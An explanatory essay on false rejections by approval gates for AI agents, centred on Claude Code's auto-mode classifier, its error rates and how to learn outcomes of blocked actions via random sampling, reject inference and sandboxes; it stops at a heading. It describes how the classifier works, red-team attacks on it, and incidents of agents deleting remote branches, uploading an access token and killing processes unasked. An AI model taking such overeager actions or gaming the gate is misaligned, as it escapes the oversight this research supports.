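# Approving a sample of borderline AI actions to learn their outcomes

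## What does a record of approved and rejected actions leave out?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and operating other software. Some of those actions can do damage, so developers often add an approval gate, which approves or rejects each proposed action before it runs. The gate can be a person, a rule or a classifier (here, a second model that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked). The overseer is whoever sets the gate's policy and is responsible for it.

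An approval gate can err by approving an action that does harm or by rejecting one that would have turned out acceptable. The second mistake, a false rejection, blocks useful work or pushes the agent into a clumsier method, and users who meet too many false rejections may switch the gate off. False rejections are also harder for an overseer to detect, because an action that never ran has no result to inspect. A rule that rejects too much can therefore stay in force for years without a recorded mistake. One remedy is to let a small, random share of low-stakes rejected actions run anyway and record what happens.

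### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a widely used approval gate. In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users accepted 93% of these prompts, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier handles most approvals instead. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan in recent versions.

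Most actions never reach the classifier. In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, the first of three tiers allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, along with narrow command patterns that the user has chosen to always allow. The second tier allows file edits inside the project folder, because version control makes them easy to review afterwards. The third tier is the classifier, which handles everything else, including shell commands, web requests, file operations outside the project and the launching of further agents. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as blanket shell access, because they would let the commands most capable of causing damage skip the classifier.

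The classifier runs in two stages. In the first, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and outputs a single yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage runs on the same input, with instructions to reason carefully before giving a verdict. Neither stage sees the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise a bulk deletion of branches on the remote server.

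After an action is blocked, the session continues. The agent receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In runs with no user present, the March design ended the process at that point. Anthropic says that in the current version, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. Users can open a list of recent denials and mark one for a retry.

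Anthropic argues that this arrangement makes false rejections tolerable, because each one requires only a single retry and the agent usually finds another way. This is good for the user but makes the gate harder to study. The session's log records the outcome of the substitute action, but there is no outcome to record for the blocked action because it never ran.

### The published error rates

Anthropic reports two error rates for the classifier. The false-positive rate, or rate of false rejections, is the share of benign actions it blocks. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

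To measure the false-positive rate, Anthropic ran the system over 10,000 real tool calls (individual actions by the agent) from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the benign calls, and the full pipeline blocked 0.4%, or about 40 calls if nearly all 10,000 were benign.

The false-negative rate comes from a much smaller set of 52 overeager actions that Claude attempted in real sessions, where an employee had denied the action or somebody flagged it later. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full pipeline missed 17%, so adding the second stage reduces false rejections but increases misses. The full pipeline's rate is uncertain because about nine misses in 52 are compatible, by a binomial calculation, with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. On a third set, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, the full pipeline missed 5.7%.

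Newer figures mostly concern misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are able to refuse, but they seem to have stopped reading the small requests. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. They stopped the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

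The August article also describes a two-week exercise in which the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic hardened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The article gives no new false-positive rate, so the 0.4% from March is still the best available figure. But that figure is for an older version, which ran on the model Sonnet 4.6. The classifier now runs by default on Sonnet 5 and has new rules, and a classifier tuned to miss fewer attacks may well reject more harmless actions too.

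*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of the classifier, using 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the scope or risk of the action vague. Among the 160 resulting actions that the classifier evaluated, the false-positive rate was 31.9% and the false-negative rate was 70.3%. This was a stress test, and ordinary traffic contains far fewer such ambiguous cases. But the gap between 0.4% and 31.9% suggests that false rejections are concentrated among borderline actions, near the gate's cutoff, and that an average over routine traffic hides them.

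### Judgements and outcomes

We can call a rejection false only if we know the action was acceptable, and two kinds of label can tell us this. A judgement label is a verdict on the action from a person, a model or an answer key, and it can be given whether or not the action ran. An outcome label records what happened after the action ran. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder of old build files. A reviewer may judge the deletion reckless because nobody named the folder, but the outcome may be that the next build recreates every file and nobody notices.

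An action can also be unauthorised without doing any damage. A user who discovers that the agent pushed code to an unapproved server may object even though nothing leaked. A useful outcome record would include that objection, so "harm" has to cover more than broken files.

Anthropic's rates are based mainly on judgements. To compute the 0.4%, someone or something had to class the employees' calls as benign. Many of those calls presumably ran at the time, under whatever permission mode the employee was using, so results may have existed, but Anthropic reports none and doesn't say what the blocked calls did or would have done. In the set of 52, some labels are an employee's verdict on an action that never happened because the employee denied it, while actions that were flagged afterwards may have had visible consequences. In the study of 1,053 testers, the experimenters decided in advance that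 the command was dangerous. Ji and colleagues scored their cases against what they call oracle ground truth, which is also a set of correct verdicts.

One comparison in the August article comes closer to measuring outcomes. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and had a model grade the severity of any harm in each one. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is useful evidence that auto mode lets through less damage than manual approval, but it doesn't show what the blocked actions would have done, because the model could grade harm only from actions that ran.

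The same article reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial at Gusto, a company using auto mode, and cites this as evidence that the gate is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it would be the same whether every denial had prevented a disaster or every denial had been a mistake.

Judgement labels take little effort to collect and are often good enough. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster), and people can evaluate that without an experiment. The labels are less reliable in less obvious cases, where the verdict may reflect habit more than thought. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on an agent's requests.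 They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference.

Training a model on past verdicts does not remove the difficulty. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected data-sharing decisions from 205 participants and built a model that predicts such decisions with 85.1% accuracy, measured by agreement with what the person chose. The scenarios were invented and no data changed hands, so participants who were too careful or too careless faced no consequences that could correct them, and the researchers found plenty of both. A model that matched its users' decisions every time would repeat all of their false rejections.

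### Feedback from one side only

This problem arose in other fields long before AI agents. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial without committing another offence only if a judge releases that defendant. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) adds the example of hiring, where an employer sees job performance only for the candidates it hires. In each case the decision-maker receives one-sided feedback, meaning that it learns the outcome only when it approves. The resulting data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for the approved cases.

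Selective labels are worse than an ordinary shortage of data, because the missing cases differ from the ones that remain. The bank usually turned applicants down for reasons related to repayment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misstates their accuracy on all applicants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to judging a new decision system with data collected under the system one wants to improve.

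Retraining on such data can make a gate more certain without making it more accurate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of a model with one adjustable number. The model accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. Retraining on those cases alone raises the number to the highest value allowed, and nothing in the data can lower it because the data include no outcomes for the type of case the model rejects.

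People also tend to fill in missing outcomes with guesses and then forget that they guessed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical datasets that record patients as healthy if they never had a diagnostic test. Doctors under-test women for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on these records may recommend fewer tests for women, which would lead to more untested women being recorded as healthy. With an approval gate, people are tempted to make the opposite guess and record each rejected action as a harm prevented.

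An approval gate's wrong approvals are therefore easier to discover than its false rejections, because they can cause visible incidents. Anthropic's internal incident log includes one agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. Engineers could study those cases and write rules against them. Some wrong approvals stay hidden, such as one that leaked a password nobody has used yet, but many become apparent eventually. A false rejection produces no incident to study, because the folder is never deleted or the message is never sent, and the agent moves on to something else.

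Users sometimes challenge a denial, which supplies a little information. Anthropic's configuration guide says that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context, and explains how to add the destination to a trusted list. A user can also have the agent retry a denied action, and if it then runs, its outcome becomes visible. But users choose denials that they noticed and already believed to be mistakes, so good outcomes from those actions are weak evidence about the other denied actions. An overseer who corrects the gate by its visible errors will still have many more occasions to tighten it than to loosen it.

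### Ten thousand actions a week

A hypothetical example shows how much the record leaves out. An agent proposes 10,000 actions a week, and its approval gate approves 9,600 and rejects 400. Suppose 60 of the approved actions do harm and, optimistically, the overseer finds out about all of them. The share of rejected actions that would have done harm could be 10% or 60%.

| | 10% of rejected actions harmful | 60% of rejected actions harmful |
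|---|---|---|
| **In the record** | | |
| Approved actions | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Approved actions that did harm | 60 | 60 |
| Rejected actions | 400 | 400 |
| Outcomes known for rejected actions | 0 | 0 |
| **Not in the record** | | |
| Harmful actions stopped | 40 | 240 |
| False rejections | 360 | 160 |
| Share of all acceptable actions rejected | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Share of all harmful actions approved | 60% | 20% |

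The upper half of the table is identical in both columns. In the first column, the gate blocks nine acceptable actions for every harmful one, so the overseer should at least consider loosening it. In the second, it blocks more harmful actions than acceptable ones. The gate's miss rate, in the last row, also depends on the rejected actions, because it is the share of all harmful proposals that the gate approves. A gate that approves 60 of 100 harmful proposals is poor, and much worse than one that approves 60 of 300.

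Waiting does not help, because after a year the overseer has 20,800 rejections on file and still no outcome for any of them. The overseer also can't use the gate's risk scores to decide between the columns, because the accuracy of those scores on rejected actions is what is in doubt.

The proposal is to learn some of the missing outcomes by letting a random sample of rejected actions run. For certain low-stakes actions that the gate would reject, the overseer sets in advance a small chance of letting each one through, called the approval probability. A random draw then decides, and the system records the draw, the probability and what happens next. An action allowed this way is called a sampled approval. If all 400 rejections were low-stakes and the overseer let 20 of them run, about 2 would do harm in the first column and about 12 in the second. Twenty outcomes give only a crude estimate,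 but they would almost always be enough to distinguish the two situations. The draw has to be random because hand-picking cases would bring back the bias of the user who retries only what looks safe. The recorded probability lets an analyst weight each outcome to represent similar actions that stayed blocked.

However, the 2 or 12 harmful actions would really happen, and the overseer would have allowed them against the gate's advice. Before accepting that, an overseer would want to know whether a simulation or a better reviewer could provide the same knowledge without running the actions, and whether that knowledge would change the policy enough to justify the harm. Twenty draws from 400 may be too many or too few, and the borderline actions may deserve a larger share of them. The overseer needs to agree in advance to a limit on losses, or harm budget. Some actions should presumably be excluded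 from the lottery whatever the limit, such as those that auto mode's hard-deny rules block unconditionally. The agent may also work out that rejected actions sometimes go through and change what it proposes, a problem that banks and courts face only in part. And someone has to answer to the people who bear a loss that the overseer deliberately accepted.

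## Can the missing outcomes be learned without approving more actions?

Running 20 of the 400 rejected actions in the weekly example would probably do some harm, so an overseer should first look for a safer method. Lenders have looked for one for decades, because they lose business when they turn away good applicants and lose money when they make test loans to bad ones. Most of their methods carry over to approval gates. An overseer can also run a rejected action on a copy of the system, an option lenders don't have.

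### Inferring outcomes from approved actions

Reject inference is lenders' term for using the records of accepted applicants to estimate how rejected ones would have repaid. In the simplest version, an analyst trains a model on accepted applicants and applies it to the rejected ones. The overseer of an approval gate could likewise train a model on approved actions and their outcomes, then use it to predict what the 400 rejected actions would have done.

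Whether those predictions deserve trust depends on why the outcomes are missing. Let X stand for everything the log records about an action, and Y for the outcome the action would have if it ran. The outcomes are missing at random if

P(approved | X, Y) = P(approved | X).

If the gate's approval is unrelated to the outcome among actions with the same logged record, approved and rejected actions with that record would have the same rate of harm. The outcomes of the approved actions can then be used to estimate those of the rejected ones. This can hold even if the gate's decisions are not random.

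The outcomes are missing not at random if the two sides of the equation differ. This happens when whoever made the decision knew something relevant that isn't in the log. Suppose two agents ask to delete folders with the same name and age. A reviewer approves one deletion and rejects the other because a colleague has told her he keeps his notes in that folder. The requests look identical in the log, so a model trained on the approved deletion would wrongly predict that the rejected one would have been harmless. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that a lender can rarely tell whether outcomes are missing not at random, because the data lack the facts needed to check. One common cause is staff overriding the scoring model because of information that isn't among the model's inputs.

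If a model has learned only from approved cases, its agreement with past rejections is not evidence that they were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, applied a model built only on applicants whom underwriters had approved to 264 rejected ones. It found that none scored as low risk and took this as a sign that the rejections reflected real credit risk. But none of the 264 had a repayment record to compare with the scores. An overseer would make the same mistake by training a second model on a gate's approvals and using it to review the gate's rejections.

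Statisticians can correct for outcomes that are missing not at random, but the correction requires a shadow variable, which is a recorded fact that helps predict the outcome but had no influence of its own on the decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable there or in a second, much larger application. Bücker argues that this was bound to happen, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any characteristic that predicts it. Usable shadow variables may be easier to find for approval gates. For example, Claude Code's classifier never sees the results of earlier commands, and those results might well help predict harm. However, the correction also assumes that every action had some chance of approval, which is often untrue of an automated gate.

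### Actions with no chance of approval

Reweighting, a common form of reject inference, can only estimate outcomes for kinds of action that have some chance of approval. The analyst estimates each approved action's approval probability from past decisions and counts the action more heavily if that probability was low. If the gate approves a certain kind of action a quarter of the time, each approved one counts as four, for itself and for three similar actions that the gate rejected. If the probability is 1 in 100, each counts as a hundred, so one unlucky outcome can greatly change the estimate. If the probability is zero, there are no approved actions of that kind to reweight.

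*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that this situation is normal wherever experts make the decisions, because experts decide the clearest cases the same way every time. The paper's example is bail in New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A model will still predict an outcome for such a defendant by extending the pattern it found among others, but nothing in the data shows whether that pattern holds for these defendants.

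*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) obtains exact estimates when outcomes are missing at random and every case has a chance of selection safely above zero. Approval gates have trouble meeting both conditions at once. If a classifier makes every decision and the overseer logs everything it reads, the outcomes are missing at random by construction. But a classifier with a fixed cutoff approves everything on one side of it and nothing on the other, so a rejected action has no approved counterpart. Human reviewers are less consistent, so they approve some actions and reject others much like them, but they also use knowledge that isn't in the log, so the outcomes may not be missing at random.

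A classifier built on a language model may sometimes give different verdicts on the same input. The overseer could measure this safely by running the classifier many times on a logged request without running the action. This would give approval probabilities for some borderline actions, but not for those the classifier rejects every time.

Exceptions to the rule don't supply the missing outcomes either. Research funders sometimes fund applications that scored below the funding line, but *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) notes that these are not a random sample of the applications below it. Somebody had a reason to pick them. A user who overrules a gate also has a reason, so the actions allowed this way are not a random sample of those the gate would block.

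### Agreement and disagreement among reviewers

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with the experts' own judgments. Their method estimates how likely each case is to be approved and, if the chance is below a small threshold, records the experts' prediction as if it were the outcome. This assumes that experts are right when they consistently agree.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 47,305 children, and the threshold was 5%. On the real records, the added labels did not change overall accuracy, partly because staff dismissed few calls consistently enough to meet the threshold. The method helped considerably in a second test with partly artificial data, but the researchers had set the outcomes so that staff were right about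 the calls they dismissed. That test shows that the method works if its assumption is true, but not how often it is true. The researchers acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception.

Shared misconceptions are a serious possibility with an approval gate. Users who approve requests out of habit will agree with one another, and classifiers built on similar language models may make the same mistakes. Reviewers will also agree about an attempt to kill processes across two thousand pods, but they tend to differ on borderline actions, where the overseer most needs agreement.

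Disagreement between decision-makers can be more useful. Some courts assign bail cases to judges at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. A lenient judge's records therefore include outcomes for some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assignment of judges as an instrument, meaning something that changes a decision but has no other connection with the outcome. This works only if the judges differ in strictness and the assignment is unrelated to anything about the case that is missing from the data.

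Suppose two reviewers are each randomly assigned 1,000 requests, all of which look alike in the log. The strict reviewer approves 600, and 30 of them do harm. The lenient reviewer approves 900, and 90 of them do harm. If the lenient reviewer approves everything the strict one would, the extra 300 approvals led to 60 extra harmful actions. About 20% of the actions on which the reviewers differ are therefore harmful, and an overseer would want to know that rate before moving a cutoff. The overseer still wouldn't know how many of the 100 actions that both would reject are harmful, so the total could be anywhere from 90 to 190 of every 1,000 requests.

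To get a single figure for all requests, Chen and colleagues must also assume, roughly, that the unrecorded facts that determine how much a reviewer's strictness matters are unrelated to the unrecorded facts that make an action harmful. In the example, their formula would give a harm rate of 20%, or 200 per 1,000, which is outside the possible range. The assumption fails there because the lenient reviewer's extra approvals are riskier than the rest, as we would expect from any reviewer with some skill. Chen and colleagues say the assumption is often implausible, and they also developed a method that uses only the range. They tested both methods on 10,459 home loans with simulated loan officers. The range-based method classified applicants more accurately, even in simulations where the assumption held.

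Approval gates rarely provide such a clean natural experiment. Claude Code users who approve more requests may also work on different projects, and successive versions of a classifier handle different traffic because they run in different months. A company whose reviewers take requests from a shared queue would come closer. An overseer could also randomly assign sessions to a stricter or a looser classifier, but the looser one would approve more actions, which is what the overseer hoped to avoid.

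### Best and worst cases

An analyst who distrusts all of these assumptions can calculate the best and worst cases instead. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives figures for the lender LendingClub in 2012: 53,367 loans with known results, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 rejected applications. The default rate across all applications would be 2.2% if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and 88.6% if every one would have defaulted. Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

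The gate in our example rejects only 4% of actions, so the range for the harmful share of all proposals is much tighter, from 0.6% to 4.6%. This is of little use to an overseer who is worried about false rejections, because the harmful share of the rejected actions could still be anything from 0% to 100%. The gate's miss rate is almost as uncertain, with a range of 13% to 100%.

Bounds can still settle some choices. Liu and colleagues evaluate algorithms on accuracy and on fairness between two groups, and show that an alternative can sometimes beat the current algorithm whatever the missing outcomes are. Similarly, an overseer might find a new rule that blocks several actions known to have done harm and changes nothing else. That rule is better whatever the rejected actions would have done. It is harder to decide in this way whether to loosen a gate, because the effect of loosening it depends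 directly on outcomes that nobody has seen.

### Loans made without screening

A few lenders have accepted nearly all applicants for a time. Researchers can hide the outcomes of those the lender would normally reject and test how well each method predicts those outcomes.

*Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) uses data on 12,208 applicants to a lender that occasionally took losses on bad loans to get an unfiltered sample. Banasik and Crook ranked 9,668 of these applicants by predicted risk, divided them into five bands and trained models as if the lender had accepted only the safer bands. A model trained on the safest band alone correctly classified 70.2% of a test group drawn from all five bands. A model trained on all five reached 73.7%, so knowing the outcomes of all the rejected applicants raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points.

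Reject inference recovered almost none of this, and reweighting made the model worse, reducing its AUC from 0.78 to 0.74. AUC, a standard measure of scoring models, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reweighting did harm because only 167 accepted applicants resembled rejected ones, and they had to represent 5,157 people, or about 31 each. Of the 167, 90% repaid, compared with 61% of the people they represented.

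About two-thirds of the possible gain came from knowing what share of all applicants would repay. Setting the model's cutoff to match that share raised accuracy from 70.2% to 72.6% with no other change. This supports the proposal to sample rejected actions, since even a small random sample gives a fair estimate of an overall share.

At the lender's real cutoff, there was nothing to gain from the rejected applicants. Banasik and Crook found that the accepted loans already included enough failures to learn from, because the lender normally accepted two-thirds of applicants and nearly 30% of those turned out badly. An approval gate is worse off because it provides few failures for training a model. In our example, only 60 of 9,600 approved actions did harm.

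Kozodoi and colleagues tested newer methods with data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally reject, so these loans represent everyone who applied. The data also included 39,579 applications that Monedo accepted in the usual way and 18,047 that it rejected. The researchers counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the normally accepted loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the random ones.

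Monedo's scoring was much better than chance, but the company still rejected many applicants who would have repaid. It historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample is typical of the same period, those rates imply that between 16% and 27% of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

The researchers then compared nine ways of correcting a scoring model for the missing outcomes. On average across four measures, only four of the nine did better than ignoring the rejected applicants. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad, which is like counting every blocked action as a harm prevented, cut the AUC from 0.798 to 0.668. The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed, raised it to 0.817. It sets aside the rejected applicants who look most and least like accepted ones, uses a simple model to guess outcomes for those it is confident about, and adds them to the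 training data over several rounds. The share of bad loans among applicants the resulting model would accept fell from 23.9% to 22.1%.

The method offers a modest improvement. In a simulation where the researchers knew every outcome, it recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by the missing data. The results also depended heavily on why outcomes were missing. An older method, designed for outcomes missing not at random, performed best when staff overrode more than about 20% of the scoring model's decisions, and very badly when they overrode none.

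Better evaluation helped much more than better training. In the simulation, testing on accepted applicants alone gave an estimate that 1.4% of accepted loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21%. The researchers instead took each rejected applicant's probability of default from an existing score, used the probabilities to draw random outcomes many times, and averaged the results. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. When the researchers used the improved estimates to choose what share of applicants to accept, they calculated an additional $29.27 on an average loan of $375, which they describe as a profit improvement of about 8%. The figure comes from a financial model with assumed loan sizes, interest rates and losses, not from Monedo's accounts.

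An overseer could try the same thing with a gate's risk scores, and the result might well be more accurate than a test on approved actions alone. But the method worked at Monedo because the existing scores were reasonably accurate for the rejected applicants, and the researchers could confirm this only with the 1,967 random loans. Without those loans, nobody could have told which four methods helped and which five made things worse.

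### Pilot training regardless of test scores

Accepting people at random may also show that a gate was right. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces selected men for pilot training with a written entrance exam, followed by a set of aptitude tests. As entry came to depend more on the tests, fewer low scorers reached training, and it became harder to check whether they would have failed. *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* (Flanagan, 1948) describes a May 1943 proposal to train about 1,000 applicants whatever their scores. Some officers thought it unwise to run a study that might reveal serious defects in a procedure that seemed to work. Others said the tests had already proved their value. Headquarters approved the study in June.

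About 40 recruiting boards across the country found the men, who still had to pass a medical examination. According to an Army Air Forces booklet on the programme, the training schools mixed them with regular cadets so that nobody could recognise them. Of the 1,143 men who entered training, 265 completed it. The table groups the men by pilot score, which combined their test results on a scale from 1 to 9. The figures for scores 4 to 6 come from subtracting the other groups from the total.

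| Pilot score | Entered training | Completed training | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 442 | 16 | 4% |
| 4 to 6 | 502 | 136 | 27% |
| 7 to 9 | 199 | 113 | 57% |
| All | 1,143 | 265 | 23% |

The scores ranked applicants well, and none of the men who scored 1 became a pilot. The entrance exam also predicted success in training. Of the 405 men who failed it, 11% completed training, compared with 35% of those who passed. Before the exam was introduced, applicants needed at least two years of college, but education was a weaker predictor. Its correlation with success in training was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the exam.

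The experiment also showed that the exam predicted success better than it had seemed to. Among 1,650 men who had already passed selection, its correlation with success was only 0.26, because the men with low scores were missing and the others were more alike. In lending, by contrast, testing scoring models on accepted applicants made them look too good. An overseer who can see only approved actions therefore can't assume that the error is in a particular direction.

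Even scores that predict outcomes well don't determine where to set the cutoff. From October 1944, the Air Forces required a score of at least 7, which would have excluded 152 of the 265 men in the experimental group who became pilots. This may have been sensible while applicants were plentiful and every failed trainee used up aircraft and instructors' time, but an air force short of applicants would have wanted a lower cutoff.

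Flanagan reports that 20 of the men in the experiment had accidents in training aircraft. Four of the accidents were fatal, and all four involved men with pilot scores below 7. Regular cadets had accidents too, so we can't attribute all of these accidents to the experiment.

### Running the action on a copy

An overseer of software can often learn what a rejected action would do without approving it, whereas a lender can't test a loan on a copy of the applicant. A sandbox is an isolated copy of files, programs and data, in which an action can run without touching the originals. In a dry run, a program reports what it would do without doing it. If a gate rejects the deletion of some old build files, the overseer can copy the project, delete the files there and run the build. If the build recreates everything, the rejection was probably false. The overseer can test all 400 rejected actions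 this way instead of a sample of 20, including dangerous ones, provided that the sandbox is truly isolated. Where a sandbox gives a reliable answer, the overseer has little reason to run the real action to learn its outcome.

A test on a copy of the system is reliable only if the copy includes everything that affects the outcome and the consequences appear during the test. A copied database may be a month old, or receive none of the traffic that makes the live one fail. A program may behave differently when it cannot reach the internet. A dry run of a push to a shared code repository lists the changes it would send but doesn't start the automatic tests and deployments that a real push triggers. Some damage also appears only long after the test, such as the loss of a file that a colleague doesn't need until the end of the year.

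People are the hardest part to copy. If an agent proposes writing to a customer, a sandbox test can confirm that the address and the attachment are correct. A second model could play the customer, but its reply would be a guess at how a real person would respond, with the same weakness as any other form of reject inference. A sandbox test also can't show whether a user would object to an unauthorised but harmless action.

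Sometimes the overseer can learn the outcome by waiting. Somebody who turns down a trade can still watch the price, and *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) uses follow-up to measure the outcomes of trades that an automated system rejected. If a gate stops an agent from deleting a folder that it considered unused, the overseer can check a month later whether anyone has opened the folder. Waiting doesn't work if the action would have changed what people did next, as sending a message usually does.

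| Rejected action | What a sandbox can show | What depends on real people or systems |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting old build files | Whether the build recreates them | Whether a colleague kept anything else there |
| Updating a software library | Whether the project's tests still pass | Whether the program copes with live traffic |
| Deleting branches on a remote server | Which changes would be lost | Whether anyone still needed them |
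| Editing a shared document | Whether the edit is correct and reversible | Whether it confuses or annoys the other authors |
| Writing to a customer | Whether the address and attachment are right | How the customer responds |
| Uploading an access token | Whether the program that needs it then works | Whether anyone else finds and uses the token |

A sandbox can show the outcomes of most actions that affect only files and programs the overseer can copy, which probably covers much of a coding agent's work. For actions that depend on people's reactions, live traffic or another organisation's systems, the overseer has to rely on a reviewer's judgement or run a real trial, as the payments company Stripe does when it lets through a few payments it would normally block. Uploading an access token is too dangerous for such a trial. Actions like editing a shared document are more suitable, because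 a mistake would do little harm and a copy of the system can't show how colleagues will react.

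## When is an outcome worth the harm it may cost?

Even a low-stakes trial, such as an edit to a shared document, can do harm. It may still be necessary, because retraining a gate only on the outcomes of actions it approved does not necessarily correct its false rejections.

### Retraining a gate that is too strict

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies decision-makers who repeatedly train a model on the cases they accepted and then accept every new case that scores above a fixed cutoff. It calls a retraining method non-exploring if the new rule never accepts a case that the old rule would have rejected. Common methods are non-exploring when they fit their data perfectly, because they change a rule only in response to errors.

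Suppose a rule rejects everything the best rule would reject, plus some acceptable cases. Those false rejections are its only mistakes, and they never enter the data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that such a rule will probably stay wrong. For example, if each of ten retrainings has at most a 1% chance of accepting anything the previous rule rejected, the chance of reaching the best rule by the end is at most 10%.

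The researchers illustrate the problem with a new bank that needs borrowers to repay 70% of its loans to break even. The bank first lends only to people above some credit score, fits a model to their repayments, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 70%. In simulations based on real US credit scores, a starting cutoff of 650 or more led to a nearly useless lending rule. The researchers drew 10,000 scores for each starting cutoff, so a shortage of data does not explain the result. More lenient starting cutoffs sometimes led to nearly optimal rules, so extrapolating from accepted cases to rejected ones sometimes works.

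Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if every kind of case has some chance of acceptance, the resulting data are enough, in principle, to get as close as one likes to the best rule. The chance can be small, and cases need not be picked at random, since accepting every hundredth one would also work. The researchers point out that accepting cases on a coin flip would be unacceptable in many settings, such as deciding whether to release defendants. A smaller chance of acceptance does less harm, but learning from the outcomes takes longer.

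### Reviewers who see only what they approve

Human reviewers can also get stuck being too cautious. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed people short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game played for money. Dean, in *The Trust Gap*, reports that each of the 120 participants could keep €7.50 or hand it to the stranger. Handing it over raised the amount to €30, and the stranger then decided whether to share it equally. Participants therefore gained or lost €7.50 by trusting someone, so trusting made money on average if more than half of the strangers would share. About 80% would have shared, but participants guessed 52%.

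One group of participants learned what every stranger had decided, whether or not they had trusted that person. A second group learned this only about the strangers they trusted, and a third received no feedback. After 56 videos, the first group had raised their estimate to 71%. *Trust as a personal resource* reports that the bias vanished in this group, although 71% is still well short of 80%. Participants in the other two groups did not notice that they had been too pessimistic. Feedback on trusted strangers alone did not correct the belief, even though each participant had dozens of chances to test it.

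How people understand their task also matters. In two recruitment experiments, *Living and Learning* (2012) found that participants trying to perform well hired few applicants and kept their mistaken beliefs, while those trying to learn hired more and corrected theirs. People also tended to assume that the applicants they rejected were unsuitable, so those who hired few came to believe that good applicants were rare. A reviewer whose job is to prevent incidents is in much the same position as the participants trying to perform well.

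In *Constructivist Coding*, learning from selective feedback did not impair people's decisions. Participants used their general knowledge of the task to interpret what they had seen, which presumably works when that knowledge is sound. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people chose repeatedly between two equally good options after early experience had biased them towards one. When only 25% of choices turned out well, people tried both options and lost the bias. When 75% turned out well, they mostly kept to the option they preferred, and the bias lasted. In the weekly example, more than 99% of approved actions turn out well, so the reviewers would have little reason to try anything else.

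Showing reviewers a better example may not be enough. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) had people who were needlessly avoiding some options watch a partner apply the best rule. This helped a significant number of them stop, but most continued to avoid options that would have rewarded them.

### Apple tasting

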